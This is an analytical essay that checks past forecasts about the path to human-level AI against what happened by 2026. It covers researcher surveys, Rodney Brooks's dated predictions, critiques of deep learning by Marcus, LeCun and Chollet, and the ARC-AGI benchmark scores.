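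These figures show how many respondents ticked each option, so they can't be read as probabilities. A respondent who was almost certain about neural networks counted the same as one who thought them worth a try. Someone who ticked all 14 options, expressing no preference, added as much to the total for neural networks as someone who ticked nothing else. The probabilities of rival outcomes must also add up to 100 per cent, but several of these options can contribute at once, as when faster hardware helps a logic-based system.

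The totals also don't show how many respondents ticked neural networks, hardware and datasets together, a combination close to what developers went on to use. The number could be anywhere from 0 to 60. Müller and Bostrom put the individual answers online, so someone could work out the exact number.

Müller and Bostrom called the list an eclectic mix and said the particular options were "not of much significance". They asked the question first mainly to make respondents think about what building such a machine would involve before giving a date. The even-spread comparison depends on which options were listed. Without swarm intelligence and robotics, for example, the even share would rise to 8.3 per cent and the share for neural networks to 10.4 per cent.

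Some people also seem to have chosen their answers rather casually. Thirty said that no method would ever contribute to high-level machine intelligence, yet only two answered "never" when next asked by what year it would have a 10 per cent chance of existing. Perhaps some of the thirty meant that no single method would be enough.

### Emulation, and the missing link to dates

The groups differed significantly on only one option, whole brain emulation. In the Oxford group, 46 per cent chose it, sharing Hanson's view, but none of the 29 most-cited authors who replied did. About 33 of emulation's 49 ticks therefore came from the Oxford group, which was drawn from one set of conferences. Without that group, emulation's overall share would fall from 29 per cent to about 16. So far the most-cited authors look right about this, though they were a small group and emulation's advocates had never promised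 it by 2026.

There is no sign that the ImageNet result changed many minds during the six-month survey. Views on neural networks didn't differ significantly between the people asked in May 2013 and those asked the previous November. This is weak evidence, because the groups were so different and the last one was small. Müller and Bostrom also ranked authors by career citations, which favours researchers who made their names with older methods.

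Müller and Bostrom found no relevant correlation between the approaches respondents favoured and the dates they gave. They had expected that there might be one. Someone who thinks a machine needs a body, for instance, might expect a longer wait. The respondents' typical date for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence was 2040, and this date apparently didn't rest on a shared idea of how to build it.

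Zhang and Dreksler's group found a similar disconnect when they repeated parts of a 2016 survey in 2019. Researchers in 2016 had given an even chance that an AI would write a *New York Times* bestseller by 2059. In 2019 the date was 2034, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that transformers' success with language may explain the change. But the date for human-level machine intelligence hardly moved, from 2058 to 2060, under slightly different definitions. Researchers had apparently noticed that one approach was getting much better at handling text, but did not conclude that it would lead to general intelligence any sooner.

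### The AAAI survey of 2025

By 2025 one approach was clearly ahead, and the question had become whether more of it would be enough. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed researchers for a report on the future of the field and received 475 replies (AAAI 2025). About 67 per cent of respondents worked mainly in universities and 19 per cent in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. More than half were in North America.

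The most quoted result of the AAAI survey is that 76 per cent of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) describe it this way in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, a report on their own survey of 4,260 researchers. They contrast the AAAI survey with surveys that treat researchers as experts who can foretell the future, which they think hides uncertainty and disagreement. But the AAAI result is also a forecast, although it has no date and uses "unlikely" instead of a numerical probability.

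The 76 per cent may also be based on fewer people than it seems, because respondents chose which of the report's themes to answer questions on. About 55 per cent answered those on reasoning, 36 per cent those on public perception of AI and 31 per cent those on robots and other embodied systems. If the questions on AGI drew a similar response, the 76 per cent is a share of roughly 150 to 260 people. These people chose to answer on AGI, and it's hard to say whether the subject would attract more enthusiasts or more doubters.

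News reports then misstated what these people had been asked. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* presented the 76 per cent as a share of all 475 respondents and described their doubts as doubts about scaling large language models. IBM's *Beyond big models* went further and reported that most of those surveyed thought deep learning alone was not enough.

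These are different forecasts. Suppose a new kind of neural network, quite unlike a language model, reaches human-level intelligence in 2032. People who doubted that scaling current approaches would work would be right, as would people who doubted language models, but anyone who said that deep learning was not enough would be wrong.

Other answers in the survey suggest that respondents were divided on this. Among those who answered on factual accuracy, 73 per cent rated research on new neural network designs as important or very important, a higher share than for any of the other five remedies. Those who answered on reasoning leaned more towards symbolic methods. Some 62 per cent of them thought human-level reasoning would require symbolic techniques to make up at least half of the system, and 25 per cent put the minimum at three-quarters or more.

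The 62 per cent is the closest thing in the survey to a forecast about a named approach, and it already looks doubtful because language models reached gold-medal scores at the mathematical olympiad months later. But "half" has no clear meaning. A model that writes a program to check its arithmetic is using a symbolic technique, and nobody has said whether to measure that technique's share by lines of code, by computing time or by how much the answer depends on it. The respondents also set a low bar for what counts as reasoning, since only 24 per cent required a formal system and a solver.

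### Why the 76 per cent is still unresolved

Nobody can score the main AAAI result yet, because researchers don't agree that any system has reached AGI and the question set no deadline by which scaling had to succeed. Without a deadline, people can always say that the next, larger model might have reached it. Even if AGI does arrive, they will argue about whether scaling current approaches produced it.

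The second argument has already begun, because "current approaches" no longer means what it meant in early 2025. OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 while the panel behind the AAAI report was working, between summer 2024 and spring 2025. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* describes such models as a recent advance that hadn't removed the basic shortcomings. Developers have since made o1's two techniques, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, standard.

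A respondent who understood scaling narrowly, as training larger networks on more text with more computation, could say that these additions prove the majority right, because developers needed something besides scaling and found it. A respondent who counted o1 among the current approaches would have to treat the same progress as evidence against the majority view. The survey doesn't show how many respondents had each meaning in mind, so later improvements in language models aren't a fair test of their answers.

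The panel's reasons for doubt are easier to check than the percentage. According to The Decoder, its researchers listed weaknesses in long-term planning, continuous learning, structured memory of past events, causal reasoning and dealing with the physical world. These are inside-view claims, and later tests can show whether each weakness remains. Models now complete much longer tasks than they did in early 2025, which counts against at least a strong version of the claim about planning.

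Company leaders were saying something very different at the time. Fortune (2025) compared the survey with a statement by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, that AGI could come as early as 2026, and noted that such predictions help to justify enormous spending on chips and power. That is a good reason to discount them. Academics also have a stake in the answer. Few universities can afford the computing power that scaling requires, so a professor has more to contribute if the field still needs new ideas. These motives don't show which side is right, but they make the 76 per cent majority in a mostly academic sample less informative than it seems.

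Researchers seem aware that the field keeps poor records of its forecasts. A majority of respondents in *AI Perception vs. Reality*, the chapter of the AAAI report that Rodney Brooks chaired, wanted a public collection of predictions about AI, with regular checks on their accuracy. Brooks had been keeping one for his own predictions since 2018.

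## Rodney Brooks's dated predictions about deep learning, 2018–2026

Brooks published *My Dated Predictions* (Brooks, 2018) on 1 January 2018, covering self-driving cars, space travel, and robotics and AI. He had entered AI as a graduate student 42 years earlier and had later directed MIT's AI laboratory. He promised to review the predictions every New Year's Day until 2050, just after his 95th birthday, so that people could hold him to them.

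Brooks has kept the promise so far. His yearly reviews show how he interpreted a prediction both before and after he knew the outcome, which is rare among AI forecasts, but they have the drawback that he scores the predictions himself.

He dated each entry with one or more of three marks:

- "No earlier than" a year means that the thing will not happen before that year.
- "By" a year means that it will have happened by the end of that year.
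- "Not in my lifetime" means that it will not happen before 2050.

An entry with both of the first two marks gives a window. None of the marks gives a probability.

Brooks predicted that people would stretch definitions to claim that things he had called distant had already happened, as someone had done in reply to a recent tweet of his. He had tweeted that people first reached the Moon without AI or machine learning, and the reply said that the spacecraft used a Kalman filter, a way of estimating position from noisy measurements, and that this counted as machine learning. In the dispute over deep learning, however, Brooks was the one who said that a predicted event had happened, and his critics disagreed.

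### The five entries on deep learning

| Forecast | Date | Brooks's verdict | A stricter verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academics talk about the limits of deep learning | By 2017 | Right | Already true when he wrote it |
| The technical press reports those limits, and the limits of reinforcement learning in games | By 2018 | Right | Right |
| The popular press starts running stories that the era of deep learning is over | By 2020 | Right | Doubtful |
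| Investors realise that a start-up needs more than "X + Deep Learning" | No earlier than 2021 | Too pessimistic | Nobody can date it |
| A generally agreed "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning emerges | No earlier than 2023, by 2027 | Right, in 2023 | Not yet fulfilled |

The first entry's deadline had passed the day before Brooks published it, so it was not really a forecast. He commented beside it that what it described was already happening.

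The first three entries predict what people would say, so they could all come true even if deep learning had no serious limits. The third is also hard to check. In January 2020 Brooks had found opinion writers, but no reporters, saying that the era of deep learning was over. A year later he counted the entry as fulfilled because *The Economist* and others had accepted that deep learning had been oversold, which is a much weaker claim than that its era had ended.

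Brooks judged his prediction about investors more harshly, writing in January 2021 that his date had been too late because many of them had already seen through the hype. This looks odd now, given that investors have since put enormous sums into companies whose main product is a very large neural network.

### Why he expected a next big thing

Brooks was convinced that something would follow deep learning because something always had. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*, Brooks (2022) recalled that neural networks had already been the next big thing three times, and that heuristic search, Bayesian inference, reinforcement learning and several other ideas had also had their turn. Brooks (2024) said his forecast had worked because "it always happens that way" and because he had found what these episodes had in common, including how long they took.

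Rodney Brooks's predictions about deep learning take a largely outside view, with past fashions in AI as the reference class. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) described his 2018 predictions as being about how fast new research ideas develop, hype spreads, companies deploy a technology at scale, and the world's economy changes. He based his estimates on 42 years of watching AI and robotics.

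Brooks later put rough numbers on three of the four in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*. He estimates that a research idea needs ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, that software typically takes another twenty years or more to spread widely, and that a technology reshapes the economy only after more than fifty years of large-scale use.

In 2018 he had also tested his rules of thumb on a past case, which few forecasters do. Engineers had defined IPv6, a new system of internet addresses, by 1996. His rules would have led him to expect universal use by about 2010, but at the end of 2017 IPv6 still carried at most about a fifth of internet traffic. He concluded that even his cautious rules could be far too optimistic.

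But he never published a full list of past big things with their dates, so nobody else can calculate his base rate. ChatGPT also fits the twenty-year figure for software badly, since it had hundreds of millions of users within three years of its release. Brooks could fairly answer that he meant the time businesses take to rebuild their work around new software, which is much longer than it takes to try a chatbot.

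When a reader suggested in 2026 that such cycles were getting shorter, Brooks told him that he was making the "this time is different" mistake. That is a poor answer, because one could check the reader's claim by measuring how fast recent technologies have spread. Moravec had also asked people to set aside a discouraging record, but he pointed to a measurable change in computing power.

### Whether language models count

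In January 2024 Brooks declared the fifth entry correct. Large language models had become the next big thing in 2023. The paper introducing the transformer had appeared in 2017, consistent with his comment that papers about the next big thing, whatever it turned out to be, had already been published. Two years later he asked himself whether he had foreseen language models and answered "No and yes". He had expected something big from 2023 onwards, but had "no idea it would be LLMs".

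One objection is that language models are a form of deep learning, so they can't be the next big thing "beyond deep learning". Brooks himself supported this in January 2026 when he described language models as built on top of the same kind of networks, with many more layers.

The best evidence against Brooks's claim is a note he wrote in January 2022, before he knew the outcome. He named transformers, unsupervised learning and foundation models (large trained models that developers adapt for particular uses) as the ideas exciting people, but complained that they all seemed to be derivatives of deep learning. If the field produced nothing else, he wrote, he would probably have to give himself "a bad grade on this prediction".

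A year later, just after ChatGPT appeared, his candidate was neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with symbolic methods. Brooks thought it had "a whiff of possibility", though he doubted it would last. He suggested that ChatGPT might count as an example, because it had other mechanisms besides the network. So at the start of 2023 he was still looking at least partly outside deep learning, but by March he had settled on language models.

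The best evidence for his claim is an exchange in the comments under the 2018 post. A reader called Yann argued that the general idea of deep learning, which he described as assembling adjustable blocks and tuning them step by step, would not go away. He said people might stop using steam engines, but not heat engines. Brooks agreed that the techniques were here to stay, and said he had meant that the hype would move to a new "poster child", which applicants to the top graduate schools would mention more often than deep learning. Language models would very probably pass that test, although nobody seems to have counted how often applicants mention each.

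The entry can therefore reasonably be read in at least two ways. Brooks was right if he meant a new centre of attention, but if he meant a new kind of method, nothing has fulfilled the prediction yet, though he has until the end of 2027.

A short calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that big things arrive at random and at a steady average rate, and let p be the chance that none arrives in a given five-year period. For the entry to be right, none must arrive from 2018 to 2022 and at least one must arrive from 2023 to 2027. The probability of that is

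p × (1 − p),

which is never more than 0.25, whatever the rate. Someone with no further knowledge should therefore have given the entry a chance of 25 per cent at most. Brooks stated no probability, so take 80 per cent as an invented figure for him.

| Reading | Brooks at 80% | Someone at 25% |
|---|---|---|
| New centre of attention (it emerged in 2023) | 0.04 | 0.56 |
| New kind of method (if none emerges by the end of 2027) | 0.64 | 0.06 |

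These are Brier scores on the halved scale, where lower is better. Brooks wins easily under one interpretation and would lose just as badly under the other, although the forecast and the events are the same in both.

Even on the generous reading, Brooks was lucky with the date, as he has admitted. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Brooks argued that it was in the public mind that December but became the big thing only during 2023. A release one year earlier would probably have made his "no earlier than" date wrong. The date also depends on whose agreement counts as "generally agreed". Brooks had reported "tremendous hype" about large language models at the start of 2022, so someone who asked only researchers might have put the date before 2023.

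He deserves little credit for saying that there were already papers on the subject. Almost every successful AI method has a long history, and if neuro-symbolic AI had succeeded instead, he could have found earlier papers on that too.

On balance, Brooks deserves credit for predicting that attention would shift and roughly when. But he wrote "beyond deep learning", and many readers in 2018 would have taken this as advice to researchers to prepare for a different method. A student who gave up neural networks on that advice would have missed the most important development of the next eight years.

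Brooks didn't always grade his predictions in his own favour. He also predicted that a conversational agent that keeps track of long-term context and doesn't fall into repeated patterns would be demonstrated in a laboratory no earlier than 2023 and deployed in 2025. In January 2026 he decided that he had been too optimistic, because language models still lacked a proper memory of past events. Chatbots could by then store notes about a user and consult them in later conversations, so a more lenient judge might have counted the prediction as a success.

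### What "no earlier than" forecasts gain when nothing happens

A "no earlier than" forecast is right if the event happens on or after the given date, or never happens. By January 2023, 14 of Brooks's predictions had proved accurate, according to a newspaper report quoted in Slashdot's *Rodney Brooks Reviews 5-Year-Old Predictions*. Some were accurate because the event had happened within his dates, and others because it had not happened before them.

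The effect was stronger in his July 2026 revision. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) settled seven more entries early. Six were "no earlier than" forecasts that he counted as right because the event plainly would not happen before the stated date. In one, he had predicted that no robot would help elderly people with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, before 2028. Brooks wrote that no robot could yet do even one of them reliably and that the real date was "much, much further away". A forecast of "no earlier than 2020" would also have been right, though even less useful.

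Brooks himself asked whether he deserved credit for predicting that something would not happen when no one was trying to make it happen. In 2018 he had predicted that American freeways would have no lanes reserved for driverless cars before 2021. He first scored this as correct, but in January 2022 he decided it had been too optimistic because nobody was working on such lanes.

Brooks's forecasts are more informative when other people have committed to earlier dates. He had collected 23 predictions by car-industry leaders about when self-driving cars would arrive. Seventeen had fallen due by the end of 2021, and by his count none had come true. Geoffrey Hinton made a similar forecast about deep learning in 2016, when he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because within five years deep learning would obviously be better than they were. In January 2025 Brooks pointed out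 that radiologists were in greater demand than ever, although they used deep learning as a tool. Brooks's expectation of slower progress was more accurate than Hinton's forecast, even though Hinton knew far more about neural networks.

The July revision also made the dispute over language models harder to follow. Brooks removed the long columns of comments, leaving only the forecasts and their dates. He kept the words "beyond deep learning" in the new table and treats the entry as settled, but what fulfilled it is now named only in the earlier scorecards. Nineteen of the 2018 predictions remain open, all with dates of 2030 or later, and five of those are marked "not in my lifetime".

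### No clear winner in neural computation by 2036

Brooks has since forecast more directly what might replace today's neural networks. He posted the forecast on social media in March 2025 and repeated it on his blog a few weeks later. He predicted in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade* that academics would produce small but influential systems that go well beyond the "linear threshold" units researchers had developed by 1960. He expected several candidates by 2036 but no clear winner.

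Rosenblatt's perceptron used units of this kind, and today's networks use a smoother version. Brooks considers the basic unit extremely primitive compared with real neurons as neuroscientists now understand them.

He expects candidates mainly for economic reasons. Training a new language model can cost billions of dollars, and its hundreds of billions of weights can take up more than a terabyte of memory, which is too much for a phone or a robot. Anyone who found a cheaper kind of unit, network or learning method could make a great deal of money. He expects no winner because of the outside-view argument that new ideas take much longer than people think to get from the laboratory to large-scale use.

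The second half of the forecast is fairly safe. By 2025 the linear threshold unit had lasted about 65 years without a successor. Laplace's rule of succession, applied year by year, gives it a

66 ÷ 76 = 87 per cent

chance of lasting another ten. This is probably too high, since researchers ignored neural networks for much of that time and now have far more money and computers for testing alternatives. Still, Brooks will not have shown much foresight if the unit survives. A clear winner before 2036 would count heavily against him.

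The wording could cause another argument. Brooks's explanation covers new units, new ways of arranging them and new ways of training them, but the forecast mentions only systems that go beyond the old units. If developers replaced the transformer with a better arrangement of ordinary units, that would not affect the forecast as written, though some people would surely say a winner had emerged. Brooks could prevent the argument by saying now whether such a network would count.

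## Predictions that language models would reach a limit, 2018–2026

Brooks mostly predicted how attention would move from one idea to the next. Gary Marcus, Yann LeCun and François Chollet argued instead from how neural networks work. Marcus has defended symbolic methods since the 1990s. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his part in creating deep learning. Chollet, then an engineer at Google, wrote Keras, a popular software library for building neural networks. Each named something he thought deep learning couldn't do, though none called it useless. Many of these claims can now be checked.

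### Marcus on abstraction

Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, drew on an experiment he had run in 1997. He trained small networks to copy a number from input to output, with one unit for each binary digit, and used only even numbers as examples. The networks copied some even numbers that were not in the training examples, but they failed on every odd number. Given 15, for instance, a network produced 14.

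Backpropagation explains the mistake. Even numbers end in 0 in binary, so the last input was always 0 during training. Backpropagation multiplies the correction to each weight by the input on that connection, so the weights from the last input never changed, and the network learned to leave the last output off. It therefore turned 15 (1111) into 14 (1110). A person would have noticed that the rule was to copy the input.

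Marcus thought networks were good only at interpolation (filling in between known examples) and not at extrapolation (going beyond them). He thought this explained many of the ten weaknesses he listed, such as that networks needed enormous numbers of examples and were easily fooled. In one study he cited, 16 reading programs answered questions about passages of text. When researchers inserted irrelevant sentences into the passages, the programs' average accuracy fell from 75 to 36 per cent.

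He concluded that there was as yet "no general solution within deep learning" to the problem of extrapolation. He wanted to keep neural networks for perception and combine them with symbolic methods for inference. An equation like *f = ma* works for any mass and acceleration, including values nobody has tried.

Four years later, Marcus criticized scaling in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022). He wrote that the scaling laws measured how well a model predicts words, not how well it understands them, and that the field "may already be running into scaling limits". Models larger than GPT-3, he said, had begun to falter on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. When GPT-3 was asked to continue a story about someone who adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, it wrote that the person drank it and died.

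His best evidence was a 2021 contest in NetHack, a computer game that generates a new dungeon every time. A purely symbolic program beat the best deep learning entry by a score of three to one. The contest was a fair test of how well programs cope with novelty, but it covered only one game, and the neural networks in it were not large language models.

### LeCun's formula for compounding errors

LeCun's best-known argument is about how language models generate text. They are autoregressive, meaning they choose a token, add it to the text and use the longer text to choose the next one.

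LeCun posted the argument on social media in 2023, and Scrapbox's *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* preserves a copy. Let e be the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

(1 − e)ⁿ.

If each token has a 1 per cent chance of error (e = 0.01), an answer of 100 tokens has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, chance of being correct. For 1,000 tokens the chance is about 0.004 per cent, or one in 23,000. Halving the error rate only doubles the length of answer a model can produce with the same chance of success. LeCun wrote that training could reduce e but that "one simply cannot eliminate the problem entirely". He wanted a model that was still fluent but not autoregressive.

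The arithmetic is correct, but Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, points out that it rests on three assumptions: the error rate is the same at every token, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from one. LeCun himself called independence "a very strong assumption" in a March 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*).

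Suppose errors cluster in hard questions. The model makes no errors on the easy half of questions and gets 2 per cent of tokens wrong on the other half. Its average error rate is still 1 per cent, but it now gets about 57 per cent of 100-token answers right and about 50 per cent of 1,000-token answers, because it always gets the easy half right.

Recovery makes an even bigger difference. Suppose a model on the right track has a 1 per cent chance of leaving it at each token, and a model off the track has a 10 per cent chance of noticing and returning. However long the text, the chance of being on track at the end settles at

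0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.01) = 91 per cent.

In the discussion of *Contra LeCun on Autoregressive LLMs Are Doomed*, a reader pointed out that a model that reasons in writing can reach a wrong answer, revise it and finish with the right one. The chance of error can therefore fall as the text gets longer.

Outside checks help too. Suppose a program can test each 100-token passage of a 1,000-token answer, and the model rewrites any passage that fails. With LeCun's formula and e = 0.01, each passage needs 2.7 attempts on average, so the model writes about 2,700 tokens in all. Without checks along the way, it would need about 23,000 attempts at the whole answer. This works only where a reliable check exists, as it does for computer code and formal proofs but not for most essays.

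LeCun could reply that an answer containing a mistake and its correction never left the set of correct answers, so that mistake doesn't count towards e. The formula would then still hold, but it would be much less useful for forecasting, because nobody could estimate e by counting mistakes, and it could be one in a hundred or one in a million. If a model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning and gets the right answer half the time, the formula implies an e of about 0.00007.

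Reasoning models such as o1 are the strongest evidence against the forecast, since they write far more than earlier models before answering, yet are right more often. Errors still compound to some extent, since models fail more often on longer tasks. Miranda proposes comparing LeCun's formula with one that lets models recover from errors, to see which better fits how success falls with length, but has not yet reported results.

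LeCun's mistake resembles Minsky and Papert's guess about multilayer networks. He applied a valid result about models that generate text without checking it to models that could learn to check their output.

### LeCun on models of the world

Besides the formula, LeCun named four things in the Lex Fridman Podcast interview that an intelligent system needs: an understanding of the physical world, persistent memory, reasoning and planning. He said that language models had none of these, or had them only in a very primitive form.

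LeCun thought text contained too little information to supply them. A large model was trained on about 10¹³ tokens, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes, which would take a person 170,000 years to read. But a four-year-old has been awake for some 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimated that the optic nerve carries about 20 megabytes a second. The child has therefore seen roughly 10¹⁵ bytes, or 50 times as much data as the model was trained on.

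The interviewer, Lex Fridman, objected that language is already compressed, so a byte of text may hold more knowledge than a byte of vision. This is a serious weakness in the comparison, because neighbouring points in an image are usually much alike, and people blind from birth learn to reason perfectly well.

LeCun wanted to build a world model, which predicts the next state of the world from its present state and a possible action. A system could use it to compare plans before acting. He proposed training one with a joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). In this method, a network summarizes a complete image and a damaged copy of it, and learns to predict the first summary from the second. Because it predicts a summary, it can capture what matters about a room without predicting every thread of the carpet.

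His clearest forecast was about reasoning. He expected that within a few years many systems would plan their answers before writing them, but said their blueprint would be "extremely different" from that of autoregressive language models. They would adjust an abstract representation of the answer until it was good enough before turning it into words. He called the alternative, generating many candidate texts and choosing the best, "horribly inefficient". He also recommended using as little reinforcement learning as possible.

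Six months later OpenAI released o1, which was still autoregressive and had learned much of its reasoning through reinforcement learning. LeCun had been right that reasoning would be the next advance but wrong about how developers would achieve it. He had observed that a language model does the same amount of calculation for every token, however hard the question. Developers worked around this by training models to write more tokens for harder questions.

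### Chollet on buying skill with data

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that test scores can't show how efficiently a system learned, because developers can reach almost any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. A program that plays chess well, for example, may have learned efficiently, or it may have had a million practice games. Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets.

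To measure this, he wrote the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each task has about three pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid and get every square right. In one task, a red shape moves towards a blue one until they touch. The tasks need only very basic knowledge, such as counting, symmetry and the idea that objects persist. Chollet kept 200 of them private so that nobody could prepare for them.

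Chollet wrote that ARC did not seem "approachable by any existing machine learning technique", including deep learning. He suggested that researchers instead write a small programming language for grid operations and search for short programs that fit the examples. He also thought that a program that solved ARC at human level could learn a wide range of other tasks from a few demonstrations. But he warned that his claims were speculative, especially if ARC turned out to have "unintelligent shortcuts".

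For several years events matched Chollet's expectations. The winner of a 2020 competition with 913 teams solved about 20 per cent of the private tasks by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Deep learning first did well in 2024, when competitors used test-time training, adjusting a network's weights on the examples in a task before it answered. OpenAI's language models o1 and o3 then made progress by reasoning at length. This history comes from *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded and which now runs the tests.

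### How the ARC scores rose

| Test | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | Competition winner, using program search | About 20% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | Best competition score, using test-time training | 53.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | Leading language model | 3.0% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | Competition winner | 24.0% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with repeated refinement | 54% |
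| ARC-AGI-2 | July 2026 | Leading language model | 92.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, official set-up | 7.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard set-up | 62.7% |

Some rows are not strictly comparable, because competition entries and commercial models face different sets of hidden tasks. Costs also vary. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 in 2025 for $2.20 a task, while the system that reached 54 per cent cost $30 a task, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026).

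ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the coloured grids but required several steps of reasoning. People take about five minutes on a task, compared with 30 seconds in the original. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) explains that a solver has two attempts at each task because some are ambiguous.

The high scores on these two tests may overstate how well models handle novelty. A developer can have a model invent millions of similar tasks, check the solutions automatically and train on the reasoning that worked. The foundation believes something like this has happened, by accident or on purpose. While testing Gemini 3, it noticed that the model correctly used ARC's colour code, in which 3 means green, although the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor the code. If the foundation is right, part of the score came from this kind of training, as Chollet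 had warned could happen. *PotARCin* (2026) examines whether a model that solves an ARC-AGI-1 task can reuse the rule on closely related ones.

The foundation designed ARC-AGI-3 to make such preparation harder. It consists of small games on a 64-by-64 grid, and nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The private games differ deliberately from the public ones. If a typical successful person needs h actions to finish a level and the model needs a, the model scores

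(h ÷ a)².

A model that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 therefore gets 1 per cent for that level, and later levels count for more than early ones. So the launch scores below 1 per cent didn't mean that models could finish almost nothing. The foundation's statement that people can solve 100 per cent of the games means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it.

In July 2026 OpenAI complained that the official ARC-AGI-3 test discarded its model's reasoning after every move. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the higher scores to keeping that reasoning and summarising old material when the conversation grew long. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation replied that it used one standard approach to make comparisons fair.

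The foundation tested GPT-6 Astra when it appeared in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7 per cent with the standard software, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves, and 99.9 per cent with OpenAI's own memory features. The lower score is the fair comparison with other companies' models. The gap suggests that LeCun was right to list memory among the weaknesses of language models, although ordinary software around the model was enough to overcome that weakness on this test.

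Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels when it ran with OpenAI's features and at its highest reasoning setting. The standard run cost about $26,000, or roughly $475 a game if that covers all 55 games in the set, whereas the foundation had paid its human players about $13 for each game they tried, plus a bonus for finishing.

### The record so far

| Forecaster | Year | Claim | Result by October 2026 |
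|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus | 2018 | Deep learning has little to offer on common-sense questions, such as whether a polyester shirt can go in a salad | Wrong. Language models answer such questions routinely |
| Marcus | 2018 | Deep learning has no mechanism for learning an abstract idea from a verbal definition | Fair at the time, but no longer true |
| Marcus | 2018 | Deep learning "may well be approaching a wall" | Wrong, if it meant that progress would soon stall |
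| Marcus | 2022 | Making models bigger will not make them trustworthy | Largely right. Models still state falsehoods with confidence |
| LeCun | 2023 | The chance of a correct answer falls exponentially with its length | Wrong as a general forecast for reasoning models |
| LeCun | 2024 | Systems that reason will have a very different blueprint | Wrong so far |
| LeCun | 2024 | Language models of the current type will not master intuitive physics | Unresolved. No model learns to drive in 20 hours, as a teenager can |
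| Chollet | 2019 | No existing machine learning technique can approach ARC | Largely right. Language models that don't reason before answering still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026 |
| Chollet | 2019 | A human-level ARC solver could learn a wide range of human tasks from demonstrations | Doubtful. ARC Prize does not treat top scores as proof of general intelligence |
| ARC Prize | 2026 | Models will need many more actions than people to solve new games | Wrong within six months, as ARC Prize has acknowledged |

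Marcus also proposed four tests in 2018, which makes his claims easier to check than those of most critics. One test was answering school science questions that require inference. In 2019 a program from the Allen Institute for AI, built largely on language models, scored over 90 per cent on the multiple-choice part of an exam for 13- and 14-year-olds. Another test was answering open-ended questions about any text, video or podcast. Models now do this well for text but less dependably for long videos.

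His third test required a program to learn many games and carry knowledge from one to the next. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 come close, but the benchmark measures how quickly a model learns each new game, not how much it benefits from earlier ones. The last test required a robot to put together a tent or a set of shelves from instructions, without a vast amount of trial and error. Nobody has shown a robot that does this reliably with unfamiliar furniture.

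Marcus disagrees with the usual reading of his 2022 essay. He told Communications of the ACM that it was about why scaling wouldn't lead to AGI. He did argue that, and the claim hasn't been disproved. But he also suggested that diminishing returns had perhaps already begun. Anyone who took that seriously in March 2022 would have been very surprised over the following year, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and then GPT-4. Because he hedged with "may" and "perhaps", as he had in 2018, the forecast can't strictly be called false, but it was a poor guide to what was coming.

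### Whether the sceptics got the change they wanted

Much of the progress since o1 has come from reinforcement learning, search and tools such as programs that run code. Sceptics reply that they had asked for this change. Marcus has argued that systems with reasoning steps and tools "accidentally vindicated neurosymbolic AI", according to the You On AI Field Guide's *Gary Marcus*.

When a model writes a program to multiply two large numbers and runs it, a symbolic system does the multiplication, and the program works even for numbers nobody has multiplied before. Marcus said networks lacked this kind of extrapolation. ARC Prize also tested Astra with the ability to run its own code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find a route, another to handle combat and a third to predict where the patrols would go.

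Astra used symbols even without running code. Its notes were full of invented shorthand such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", which recorded a plan for moving coloured mechanisms. Supporters of symbolic AI could say that the model solved the games by doing what they recommend.

But a neural network trained on text and feedback produced that notation itself, including the symbols, the rules and the choice of when to use them. Earlier advocates of symbolic methods expected people to design the representations, and in 2018 Marcus looked to cognitive psychology for the innate machinery to build in. Astra also scored 62.7 per cent on the standard test, where it could not run code. The code tool is useful, but it depends on the network, and the system is still capable when the tool is removed.

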